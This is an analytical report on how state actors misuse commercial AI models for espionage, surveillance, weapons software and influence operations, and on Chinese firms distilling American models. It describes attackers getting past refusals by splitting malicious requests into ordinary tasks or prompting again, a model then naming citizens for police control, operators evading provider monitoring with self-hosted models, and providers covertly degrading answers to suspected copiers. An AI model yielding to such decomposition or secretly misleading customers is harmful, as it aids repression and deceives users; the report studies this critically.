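Claude designed and wrote software for this system, but the intelligence service runs the system on its own computers with local models. When Anthropic closed the account, the consultant lost Claude's engineering help, but the service kept everything already built.

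China's and Iran's security agencies used models more for analysis. Anthropic describes a Chinese religious affairs operation that compiled files on Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists, Taiwanese Presbyterians and Falun Gong. The templates had a heading for anything that could give officials leverage over the person. A single office produced thousands of investigations a month, work that had once taken many teams. Even 2,000 a month would be about 90 every working day, more than a small office could read closely, so the count is little evidence of the files' quality.

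An Iranian unit had Claude analyse 155,216 tweets and came away with 39 opposition and diaspora accounts to watch.

### Weapons

The six weapons cases come from China (three), Russia (two) and Yemen (one). In four of them, people used Claude to write weapons software or design documents, and in the other two they used it to buy restricted goods or gather intelligence on a foreign weapon.

A group in northern Yemen had Claude write guidance software for a rocket. The group ran several copies of the model at once, one to write code, one to do research and one to review. It test-fired the rocket. The test apparently failed, and within hours the group asked Claude why. Anthropic found no evidence of a working weapon, but the group had already built simulation tools that run without Claude.

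A Chinese researcher built a program that recommends which enemy air defences to suppress first. Anthropic links the researcher to research institutions including the Chinese military's Academy of Military Sciences. The researcher changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan midway through the project. In Russia, a small team wrote software for a swarm of attack drones that could choose targets, including people, and detonate without a human decision. The team tested it in simulation and loaded parts of it onto real circuit boards. Anthropic considers them freelancers, not a state body, and could not verify their claim of funding from the defence ministry.

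In the weapons software cases, the users already had the hardware and the expertise. What they lacked was enough programmers.

### Which states appear

Other companies' reports describe similar actors. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, covers two influence campaigns, one run from Russia and one from Iran. The Russian campaign set up a research centre that hired people in Latin America to interview experts and write reports. These employees apparently did not know who they worked for, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. The Iranian campaign used seven invented journalists to place nearly 100 articles with about a dozen outlets.

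The Chinese cases OpenAI has reported mostly involve contractors and local officials. In June 2026 it banned accounts that it traced to a private company probably working for provincial governments. The company's staff had generated posts blaming AI data centres for Americans' electricity bills, according to CNA's *China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to help create fake Facebook personas, avoid detection*. Digital Watch's *AI misuse exposed as OpenAI details global disinformation and scam networks* reports that in February an investigation linked other accounts to Chinese law enforcement.

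Google sees more hacking, partly because it owns Mandiant, which investigates break-ins. Financial Express' *Google report warns of AI-powered cyberattacks becoming more autonomous* (2026) describes a Chinese espionage group that tried to use Google's Gemini to build a system to automate the first stages of an intrusion. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* says Google also reported on a North Korean group that attacked cryptocurrency companies. The Israeli news site Ynet reports that an Iranian government group used Gemini for target research and phishing messages.

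| | Countries linked to the cases | Main uses | What the company thinks AI added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Russia, China, Iran, Mali, United Arab Emirates, Yemen | Espionage, propaganda, surveillance, weapons software | Speed, scale and depth, with familiar methods of attack |
| OpenAI | Russia, China, Iran | Covert influence, some planning of surveillance | Efficiency and better language, with mostly old methods |
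| Google | China, North Korea, Iran | Hacking and phishing, some influence work | Much greater speed and scale, few new methods |

These lists cover only customers who broke the companies' rules. Almost any state work from Russia or Iran breaks those rules, because the companies block users there. A government that buys a model under contract would appear only if it went beyond the terms. American agencies are therefore missing for reasons unrelated to how much they use AI.

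Anthropic links one user, with high confidence, to officials of the United Arab Emirates, which has close ties to Washington. The user ran about 300 fake influencer accounts and wrote testimony about the war in Sudan for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council, with instructions that neither speech mention the UAE. In its overview of influence cases, Anthropic describes testimony delivered in a live session of the council, but in its detailed account it says it cannot confirm that any of the testimony reached its intended audience.

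### What AI adds

Researchers call the difference that AI makes to an attacker "uplift". Anthropic defines it as how much more harm an actor did with AI than they would have done without it, and judges it by speed, scale and depth. The provider can observe only the harm done with AI. Nobody knows, for example, what Midnight Blizzard would have stolen in the same months with its usual staff and tools.

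The 2025 figure of 80 to 90 per cent looks like a measurement of uplift, but it needs an assumption to become one. If AI does a share *a* of the work and people's part of the job stays the same, a team of fixed size can run

$$\frac{1}{1-a}$$

times as many operations. That is five times as many at 80 per cent and ten times as many at 90. However, the formula needs the share of working hours, and a share of steps can be very different. If the automated steps used to take only half of the team's time, the team can run twice as many operations, even if those steps are 90 per cent of the total. More operations also do not mean equally more harm, since the Chinese group breached only a few of its targets.

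Anthropic notes that a person directed every step of several of the worst break-ins in its 2026 report. The attacks relied on known weaknesses such as stolen passwords and outdated software. Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, likewise said in November that attackers mostly go after known, unfixed problems "just with much greater speed and scale".

A Chinese-speaking operator who knew no Arabic used Claude to try to recruit informants in Syria who could report on Uyghur units in the new Syrian army. Claude wrote the messages in Syrian dialect, translated the replies as they arrived and checked the drafts in the role of an Arabic-speaking expert. The operator could not have held these conversations alone, but China's security services can hire Arabic speakers, so Claude only saved the state staff and time. Anthropic thinks, with low confidence, that the operator was a contractor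 for those services.

Foreign models probably help governments most when they have few engineers of their own, although most of the reports are about large powers. Mali's intelligence service might have struggled to find and pay a team able to build Lakana 360, but one consultant with a subscription to a foreign model was enough.

Finding unknown software flaws comes closest to a new ability. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates had Claude search network equipment for such flaws around the clock, and one of its automated processes produced more than a dozen possible ones in a month. According to Digital Watch's *Google warns adversaries are industrialising AI-enabled cyberattacks*, Google reported in May 2026 the first case in which it believes an attacker used AI to develop an attack on a previously unknown flaw. The attacker was a criminal rather than a government.

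For governments deciding whether to restrict access to American models, the relevant comparison is with the models a state could still use, rather than with having no AI. A state that loses access to Claude can download an open-weight model that is, by Raschka's measure, about three months behind, so the uplift from the American model is whatever advantage those months provide. Many users put up with VPNs, rotating accounts and the risk of exposure, which suggests that they value that advantage.

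### Influence operations and their audiences

Companies rate influence campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for material that stays in one community on one platform, to 6, for a campaign that leads to a policy response or violence. None of the five campaigns in OpenAI's first report on influence campaigns, in May 2024, scored above 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*. The Russian campaign in Latin America got a 5, the highest score OpenAI has given, because politicians in several countries had commented publicly on its material.

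The rise should not be credited to AI, because people did much of the work that reached the public. Salaried researchers wrote the centre's reports. In Peru, the operators posed as education officials and told schools to hold events about the Ukrainian nationalist Stepan Bandera. Some schools did and sent back photographs, according to the operators' own reports, recounted in Lautman's *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*. Stories about the events then appeared in the press, and a Polish member of the European Parliament responded to one. ChatGPT translated and edited material and helped write the reports to the operators' superiors. OpenAI concluded that AI made the groups more efficient and fluent but that their methods largely resembled those of earlier campaigns, according to Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled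 influence operations*.

The operators' internal reports are also poor evidence of success. The operators asked ChatGPT to find incidents in the target countries that they could claim credit for, even ones they had nothing to do with. The contractor's files that OpenAI read show what the contractor told its client, and contractors have a reason to exaggerate.

The American researcher Linvill, whose team studies Chinese influence campaigns, called China's AI work "interesting but not effective" in The Executive Brief's *OpenAI says China-linked accounts stoked US data-centre backlash over electricity prices*. He also doubted that China would use OpenAI's product if it seriously wanted to influence the debate about data centres. His view fits the June case, in which the posts drew almost no genuine response. His reasoning does not hold for spying, since Midnight Blizzard, one of the most serious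 spying groups, used Claude at every stage.

AI-written text can persuade people in experiments, but most of these campaigns failed because hardly anyone saw the text.

### What a provider can see

A model provider can see an operation while its operators are planning it, which a social media company usually can't, but the provider then loses sight of it. Anthropic writes that its view of influence campaigns ends once they go live, so it relies on other companies, journalists and public sources to learn what happened next.

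An AI company sees only the part of an operation that uses its own model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese influence operator who used more than one company's model, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probable Russian campaign that used ChatGPT to write prompts for other companies' video generators. If one company's model plans a campaign, another's translates it and a third's makes the pictures, each company may see only a fragment that looks harmless.

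Splitting up the work or prompting further can also get past refusals. One Iranian developer of surveillance malware made ten openly malicious requests, and Claude refused nine. When the developer broke the work into small, ordinary programming tasks, the safeguards worked less consistently. In a Chinese case, Claude refused to write a weekly police report on keeping order, then complied after further prompting and named ten private citizens for the police to "control".

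Nobody can work out from the published cases how common state use is or whether it is growing, because Anthropic describes them as the most notable and novel it found, not as typical misuse. Careless users are probably also more likely to be caught. The Iranians who named their employers were easy to attribute, but a disciplined intelligence service that never mentions its purpose may look like any other software company.

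The companies benefit from these reports, which advertise how closely they watch their services and, in dramatic cases, what their models can do. Anthropic argues for tighter controls on China, and its report includes examples that support that position. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts posing as a fake Israeli think tank* notes that an earlier Anthropic claim, that Claude Mythos had found thousands of severe software flaws, rested on 198 manual reviews. Anthropic's admissions in the September report that Claude helped build tools for police states and that its safeguards missed much of the work are easier to believe than the parts that flatter the company.

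### Outside checks

Outsiders have confirmed several of the operations, though usually not what AI did in them. Microsoft reported on one of Midnight Blizzard's methods in July 2026, two months before Anthropic described the group's use of Claude. Anthropic shares intelligence with other companies, so the two accounts may not be fully independent.

In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking user had Claude write news for a local radio station and score its journalists on loyalty. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, tipped Anthropic off to the account and independently confirmed who was involved. Anthropic ties the user to an influence organisation once run by Wagner that came under the SVR's control in late 2023. Lautman raises the possibility that the same organisation was behind OpenAI's Latin American case. If so, one Russian agency was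 using models from two American companies without their knowledge, possibly while a second branch of the agency was hacking with Claude.

Reporters have followed up some of OpenAI's cases with the people and newspapers involved. In August 2026 OpenAI banned Russian accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank in Israel. Fortune (2026) contacted an academic listed as an author on the institute's website, and she had not known it was using her name. The institute maintains that it is a real think tank. One of the articles by the invented Iranian journalists reached a US newspaper, the *Port St. Joe Star*, through an organisation that had supplied it for years. The publisher told the *Washington Post* that this was why he had not checked the writer's identity, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT is already being weaponized to publish war propaganda in US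 newsrooms*.

Checks of this kind work for published material but not for a dossier in a police database or a conversation with an informant. In those cases the prompts are the main evidence, and only the provider has them.

### Models that nobody watches

Closing an account disrupts its user less each year. One reseller platform served life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not sell Claude, and its operator returned within days of a ban. The platform also began using other companies' more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse.

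A state can also run a model itself instead of using a commercial service. A Chinese espionage group that targeted American medical institutions ran an open model inside its victims' own cloud accounts, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. The victims paid for the computing, and no model provider could see the prompts. The Chinese researcher with the Taiwan scenario had already connected the targeting program to a model on an internal network, and used Claude as well.

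Stricter monitoring will also push some states toward models they run themselves. These states would have to accept somewhat lower quality, and AI companies would lose one of the few ways outsiders can see how security services use AI. If next year's threat reports name fewer governments, readers could not tell from the reports alone whether the safeguards are working or the governments have switched models.

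## Copying a rival's model through its answers

Some of the models that states can run themselves may be as good as they are partly because of distillation, which means training on a stronger model's answers. AI companies routinely distill their own large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. The US and Chinese governments are arguing about companies that distill a competitor's model without permission.

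### From probabilities to sampled text

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean gave the technique its name in 2015, while working at Google. Their method trains a "student" model to match the whole list of token probabilities that a "teacher" model produces at each step. If the teacher's probabilities at temperature $\tau$ are $p_\tau(v)$ and the student's are $q_\tau(v)$, training reduces the loss

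$$L=\alpha\,\tau^2\sum_{v}p_\tau(v)\ln\frac{p_\tau(v)}{q_\tau(v)}-(1-\alpha)\ln q_1(y)$$

Here $y$ is the token that came next in the training text, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the teacher's weight relative to that text. The sum is zero when the two lists are identical and grows as they differ more. A temperature above 1 raises the small probabilities, so the student also learns from the teacher's second and third choices. The factor $\tau^2$ keeps the teacher's part of the loss from shrinking as the temperature rises.

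The teacher's less likely answers are also useful for training the student. Suppose the teacher continues "The capital of Australia is" with Canberra 90 per cent of the time, Sydney 6 per cent and Melbourne 2 per cent. From this one example, the student learns both the right answer and which wrong answers are plausible.

An outsider can rarely copy a model this way. A paid service usually returns only the text, or at most the probabilities of a few leading tokens, and two companies' models may split words into different tokens, so the lists would not line up. The copier instead collects questions and answers, and trains the student to continue each question $x$ with the teacher's answer $y_1, y_2, \dots$ one token at a time:

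$$L=-\sum_{t}\ln q(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

This is the imitation stage of ordinary post-training, except that a rival's model writes the sample answers instead of people. With unlimited answers to the same question, the result would approach that of the original method, because a token with a probability of 6 per cent would appear in 6 per cent of the answers. From the single answer "Canberra", the student learns nothing about Sydney, so some copiers collect several answers to each question. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) describes a team from Xidian University and a Chinese paramilitary police laboratory that had OpenAI's InstructGPT answer each question eight times and corrected the weaker answers by hand.

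A copier can also use the stronger model as a judge. The copier's own model writes answers, the stronger model scores them, and training rewards high scores. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek of using Claude this way.

### What carries over

Copying works well for a narrow skill that the rival model's answers show in full. Researchers in a unit of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) had GPT-3.5 summarise computer code and trained smaller models on the summaries. The smaller models' summaries did not differ significantly from GPT-3.5's in accuracy, completeness or concision, according to Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute.

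A model's reasoning is harder to copy than its answers and more valuable to a rival. The written steps of a mathematics solution, unlike the final answer alone, give the model being trained a method it can use on other problems. Some developers therefore hide these steps. Claude summarises its reasoning before it responds, which Anthropic says makes copied transcripts less useful for training.

Anthropic found in its own experiments that distillation could greatly improve a model's reasoning, coding and use of software tools, with fewer exchanges than Chinese laboratories had collected. It also found that a distilled model could help with dangerous tasks in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contained little about them. Anthropic published no figures, so outsiders cannot judge how large the gains were or how good the model was before distillation. Just Security's *The Case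 for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which argues for sanctions, concedes that the gain from any particular campaign is difficult to measure from outside.

Distillation transfers broad knowledge poorly because the student model learns only from the teacher model's answers to the questions someone asked. If a developer collects only answers to coding exercises, the student won't learn the history of Peru's districts, even if the teacher can describe it in detail. In a Reuters report that NDTV carried as *Chinese Researchers Used OpenAI, Anthropic Models To Train Domestic AI*, Trevor Koverko, co-founder of the AI data company Sapien, described distillation as transferring "selected capabilities into a cheaper, locally controlled system".

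A model trained on a rival's answers does not necessarily inherit the rival's safeguards. If it is trained only on helpful answers, it has no examples of refusal to imitate. Anthropic and US officials treat this as a major danger, but the copier can add its own safeguards. GLM-5.2, made by Zhipu, one of the companies accused of copying, refused most of CAISI's openly malicious hacking requests.

### How much text 16 million exchanges contain

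In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It did not publish the number of tokens. If an average answer had 2,000 tokens, or about 1,500 English words, the total would be

$$16{,}000{,}000\times 2{,}000=32{,}000{,}000{,}000$$

tokens. The training set CulturaX has 6.3 trillion, about 200 times as many. Souly and colleagues pretrained their models on 20 tokens for each parameter, and at that ratio 32 billion tokens would be enough for a model with 1.6 billion parameters, far too small to compete with Claude. If the answers averaged 10,000 tokens because they included long reasoning, the total would be 160 billion, still only 2.5 per cent of CulturaX.

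The exchanges are therefore mainly useful for post-training, and only to a company that already has a capable pretrained model. But 16 million examples is a very large number for post-training. In 2024 researchers linked to the Chinese military adapted an old version of Meta's Llama with 100,000 military dialogues. In *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, Pomfret and Pang quote Joelle Pineau, a Meta vice president, who called this "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most models. A small amount of later training can still change a model substantially. Waight and colleagues made Llama 2 much more favourable to Beijing with only 6,400 examples of scripted news.

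### The accusations of 2026

OpenAI and Microsoft claimed in early 2025 that DeepSeek had trained R1, its first widely known reasoning model, partly on ChatGPT's answers, according to FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026). On 12 February 2026 OpenAI repeated the charge in a letter to the House of Representatives' select committee on China. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories and of using new methods to get around OpenAI's defences, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026).

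Anthropic published its own accusations on 23 February, naming DeepSeek, Moonshot and the Shanghai company MiniMax. It counted about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and 16 million exchanges. It attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot, and just over 150,000, or about 1 per cent, to DeepSeek, the best-known of the three. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to that model within a day.

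DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks these were probably meant to teach DeepSeek's models to steer conversations away from banned subjects. If so, an American model helped a Chinese company comply with China's speech rules.

The White House made the same accusation in April. Michael Kratsios, its science and technology director, wrote that copying let foreign companies release models that seemed to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. He added that copying could remove protections that keep answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports. The phrase echoes Trump's 2025 order on the models that federal agencies may buy.

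In a letter dated 10 June to the two senior members of the Senate Banking Committee, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of using almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*). The exchanges took place between 22 April and 5 June, an average of about 640,000 a day. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters.

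Anthropic's September report, the one that covers Russian espionage and the surveillance system in Mali, gives larger figures for five companies.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges, at least | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
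| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

These figures can't be added to the June figure for Alibaba, because the periods overlap. They are also not counts of training examples. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as their own. Moonshot did this with almost 300,000 requests in ten days and saved at least some of them for training. In most of its exchanges, Zhipu used Claude to clean up transcripts it had already collected. If each exchange averaged 2,000 tokens, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain about 300 billion tokens, or 5 per cent of CulturaX. At 10,000 tokens each, they would contain 1.5 trillion, enough for Alibaba to use some of the text in pretraining as well.

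The report's most striking claim is that the redirected requests brought material from the Chinese military to an American company. It rests on one user, whom Anthropic considers "likely affiliated with the PLA" without explaining how it reached that view. This person gave what they thought was Moonshot's Kimi footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, including some outside military sites, and asked whether somebody under surveillance was behaving abnormally. If Anthropic is right, a Chinese company exposed a Chinese military user's data to an American one, but this is not evidence that the army was copying Claude. DeepSeek similarly passed on live passwords for a Russian government database, from a user working with data from an agency associated with the defence ministry.

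On 8 September the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI made the accusation official. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu. The agencies write that the six have extracted "billions of tokens" in millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They do not allege that the government ordered it.

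### What the advisory can and cannot support

The agencies' main conclusion is that distillation is "not a supplement" to these companies' AI development but its "critical core". They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, and do not estimate what share of any model's training data or ability came from American models' answers. Scale alone does not show how much distillation contributed, because billions of tokens are a tiny share of a large model's pretraining data, but a small amount of good post-training data can matter a lot. Only the accused companies could measure the contribution, by training the same model with and without the copied answers. Cheung, who strongly criticizes the practice, calls distillation "essential" to the rise of Chinese models but concludes that its role is "not decisive".

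The agencies' list of copied models is hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. The agencies say DeepSeek copied 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3, released in December 2024, and R1, released in January 2025. Of the 12, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps an entry called "GPT-4 Mini" existed when R1 appeared. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, the first Gemini 2.5 preview in March, Claude Sonnet 4 in May, Grok 4 in July, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September.

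The agencies may mean later versions with the same names. DeepSeek updated V3 in March 2025 and R1 at the end of May, and FDD notes that some developers accused it of copying Gemini after the R1 update. Claude 3.7 and the Gemini previews could have contributed to that version. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 could only have contributed to versions from August or later, and Sonnet 4.5 could hardly have contributed to anything before V3.2, fully released in December 2025. The list therefore fits only if the family names include later versions and the period is longer than stated. It may still record real requests, but it is not evidence that American models' answers produced the R1 that shook stock markets in January 2025. The evidence for that model is OpenAI and Microsoft's earlier suspicion.

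The agencies also challenge DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million because it leaves out the data acquired through distillation. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 gives that figure as the cost of the final training run, excluding earlier research. Adding the price of the answers would probably not change it much. At $20 per million tokens, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic counted in February would cost about $6,000 if each used 2,000 tokens. DeepSeek would have had to buy 280 billion tokens to spend another $5.6 million. The agencies' objection is stronger if they mean what DeepSeek would have spent to produce equally good answers itself, but that would require estimating another organization's research budget, and they give no estimate.

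Another entry does not fit Anthropic's account. The agencies write that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which it released in July 2026. In Anthropic's September report, the vast majority of the requests Moonshot relayed went to Opus, and the only attempt to copy Fable described there is Zhipu's, which Zhipu abandoned because of Fable's safeguards. Fable was also unavailable for part of that summer because Anthropic disabled it worldwide after the Commerce Department restricted it on 12 June, though weeks can be enough for post-training. The agencies may have evidence that Anthropic lacks or chose not to publish, but they present none. Their list of Moonshot's sources also includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released as an open-weight model.

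Other evidence of copying comes from the Chinese models themselves. A team led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences got Alibaba's Qwen-Max to identify itself as Claude and DeepSeek-V3 to name OpenAI as its creator, Cheung reports. This is suggestive, but the web has been full of chatbot transcripts since 2022, and a model could pick up the name from them without its developer ever using OpenAI's models. A watermark, a statistical pattern that a developer builds into a model's choice of words, would be stronger evidence because it can survive in another model trained on those words. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in a speech in July that the government had found American watermarks in many Chinese models, but his claim is hard to check.

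There is good evidence that Chinese companies collected American models' answers on a large scale. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all described it, and Anthropic traced some accounts to named researchers. But the companies have an interest in the claim, and the agencies may have relied partly on their data, so these are not four independent findings. How much the answers improved the Chinese models is unknown.

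### Chinese military researchers

Reuters looked for military use of distillation in more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, many of them collected by Cheung. The clearest case is the unit that trained a Chinese model on GPT-3.5's code summaries. Its researchers wanted help with sensitive military source code but considered outside models unsuitable for classified material, so they trained one that could run entirely inside military networks. Reuters describes the unit as one for military intelligence and cyberwarfare, while Cheung thinks it may belong to the Rocket Force, which operates China's missiles.

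Researchers at the North University of China, which has close ties to the arms industry, used Claude 3 Haiku to generate training data for a program that classifies social media posts. They suggested the program could help with monitoring and content moderation.

Two other examples in the Reuters story are less relevant to American companies. The National University of Defense Technology shrank an image-processing model to fit on drones, and the Academy of Military Sciences shrank a target-recognition model for simulated operations at sea. Reuters names no American teacher model in either case, and engineers everywhere compress models to fit small devices.

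GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku were already old and cheap when these papers appeared. Cheung points out that Chinese journals take one to two years to publish, so the papers describe work with the models of 2023 and 2024 and probably understate what researchers are doing now. But the engineering is fairly ordinary, and neither Reuters nor Cheung shows that an army unit used any of these systems in an operation.

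Chinese military researchers also worry about copying. In a January paper, researchers at the Army Engineering University warned that an opponent could reconstruct a model's abilities from its public answers, and proposed ways to mask the information those answers reveal.

### Denials and the charge of double standards

China's government rejects the accusations as AI "hegemonism" and argues that American companies do the same. In July, Moonshot denied that it had built Kimi K3 through distillation and credited its own innovations. After the September advisory, embassy spokesman Liu Chang called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development, and none of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

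Some evidence supports the claim that American companies also distill rivals' models. In written testimony to the House committee on China, Mahmood (2026) listed Elon Musk's xAI among the American firms that have accused Chinese ones of distillation. But Musk admitted under cross-examination that xAI had trained its models on OpenAI's output, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*.

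American companies are divided about what to do. On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter with Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face that urged policymakers not to confuse a normal development method with unauthorised collection of data, and called for narrow legal and commercial remedies for the latter. Caixin Global, a Chinese business news service, reports that Meta then released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, and stressed that it had used distillation throughout training. The division follows the companies' interests fairly closely. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models, while Nvidia sells chips to anyone who trains models and Hugging Face hosts open ones. Microsoft's position is less clear, since it signed the letter but was also among the first to report DeepSeek's activity.

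Critics also accuse the American laboratories of hypocrisy, because they trained their own models on other people's writing. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* points out that artists, authors and news organisations are suing them for copyright infringement. After Anthropic's February post, Musk called the company "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale".

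Just Security answers that the Chinese companies used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts, that copyright owners can sue American laboratories in American courts, and that Washington has a security interest in the matter regardless of what the laboratories did. The first two points are good ones, since opening accounts with stolen credit cards is fraud whatever the account holder copies, and an American novelist has a realistic chance of collecting damages from OpenAI, while OpenAI would struggle to collect any from DeepSeek. But the answer succeeds only if the complaint is about fraud and security. If the complaint is that somebody used text against its owner's wishes to build a competing product, newspapers have the same complaint against OpenAI.

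### Worse answers for suspected copiers

The agencies advise AI companies to watch for unusual accounts, share what they find, and subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), a provider can limit how deeply the model reasons, vary how it reaches the same correct answer, or make its style inconsistent. It can also move the account to a weaker model without telling the customer. Once it has confirmed the copying, it can secretly alter the answers in other ways.

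These measures make the copied text less useful for training. Student models learn from regularities, so they learn less from inconsistent reasoning, and answers from a weaker model limit how much they can learn. The agencies also suggest adding controlled noise to outputs, a technique called differential privacy, but stronger noise makes answers less accurate for all users.

An innocent customer may also receive them. The warning signs include use around the clock, individual subscriptions with a company's volume of traffic, and new accounts that reach their limits immediately. A small software firm that leaves coding agents running overnight would show all three. Even an accurate detector would flag many such customers, because there are so many more of them than there are copiers. If a share *b* of accounts belong to copiers, and the detector catches a share *d* of those and wrongly flags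 a share *f* of the rest, then the proportion of flagged accounts that are innocent is

$$\frac{(1-b)f}{(1-b)f+bd}$$

Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts and 25,000 belong to copiers, about as many as Anthropic attributed to Alibaba. A detector that catches 90 per cent of the copiers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other accounts would flag about 22,500 copiers and 99,750 innocent customers, so 82 per cent of those getting altered answers would be innocent. If it wrongly flagged only one innocent account in 1,000, that share would be 31 per cent. Providers can identify copiers more accurately by linking accounts into groups, as Anthropic does, before they act.

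The Next Web objects that customers wrongly suspected of copying would have no way to know they were getting worse answers. This matters most when the provider substitutes a weaker model, since a customer could rely on its code or medical summary while paying for the better one. Varying the steps that lead to a correct answer does much less harm. A ban is harsher, but the customer notices it and can appeal.

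The agencies also accuse the Chinese companies of using advanced quality checks to detect altered answers. Professional copiers might therefore notice the alterations and go elsewhere, while a small business with no reason to check would keep using the bad answers. Nobody seems to have published a test comparing how much altered answers harm a student model with how much they harm an honest customer.

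Altered answers could also corrupt audits. Auditors may ask the same question 100 times, as Pan and Xu did, and a provider's detector could easily mistake that for distillation. An auditor who received deliberately inconsistent answers might report them as political bias. The agencies recommend that providers who change a model's behaviour inform safety researchers and outside evaluators, but a provider may not know that a university team with an ordinary account is running an audit.

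Most of Anthropic's published measures are visible to users. It blocks requests and bans accounts when it is confident that they are being used for copying, asks suspicious users to verify their identity, and shows all customers the same kind of summary of Claude's reasoning. But in February it was also developing ways to make answers less useful for copying "without degrading the experience for legitimate customers", which is difficult.

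### Laws and sanctions

Anthropic's post accused the three companies of breaching its terms of service and regional restrictions, though Fortune (2026) wrote that the accusation was of violating "corporate law". Such terms are hard to enforce against a company in Beijing that signed up under false names. An intellectual property specialist told Caixin that American companies lobbied instead of suing because neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation.

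Copyright helps little because it protects how a text expresses something, not the ability to produce such texts. Cheung reports that Han Shuo, a Chinese legal scholar, used this argument to conclude that the American companies' bans on distillation are practically unenforceable. Han proposes that Beijing let Chinese developers copy foreign models for a set fee, without needing the owners' consent. Trade secret law is also uncertain, since courts would have to decide whether answers a company sells to the public are secret. According to Just Security, a charge of unauthorised computer access might fit better because of the false accounts, though American prosecutors could rarely arrest anyone in China.

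Export controls do not cover the practice either, Osmonbekov (2026) notes. Just Security proposes sanctions in three stages, each with published conditions for lifting them:

1. The Commerce Department would put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List, so that American suppliers would need a licence to sell to them and would normally not get one.
2. The president would declare a national emergency over the copying of AI models. The government could then bar American cloud companies from renting the three companies computing power for training, and sanction the individuals responsible.
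3. If the copying continued, the government would freeze the companies' assets and penalise foreign firms that helped them.

The first stage, adding a company to the Entity List, has already failed to stop Zhipu. The Commerce Department listed it in January 2025 over its military links, and Anthropic still attributed 3.4 million exchanges to it in the summer of 2026. The listing limits what Zhipu can buy from American suppliers, but its staff can still get answers through false accounts. The listing might hinder copying indirectly, because a company needs advanced chips to pretrain the model that it improves with the answers. Anthropic uses this argument to defend chip controls.

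The later stages would hurt the companies more but also carry more risk, since China could restrict exports of the heavy rare earths that American industry depends on. Freifeld reports that the Commerce Department had held off blacklisting DeepSeek to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, although a government committee had judged the company a security risk. The Pentagon added Alibaba to its list of Chinese military companies in June, and Alibaba is challenging the decision.

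The US government has mostly organised cooperation. A presidential memorandum of 5 June requires agencies to work with companies against malicious distillation, Caixin reports. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google coordinate through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, and both houses of Congress are advancing bills, according to Fudan University in Shanghai. One proposal from a 2025 hearing would make it a crime to intentionally distil a model in breach of its terms of service. Unless Congress drafted the law narrowly, it could also apply to American start-ups and university researchers who train small models on a chatbot's answers.

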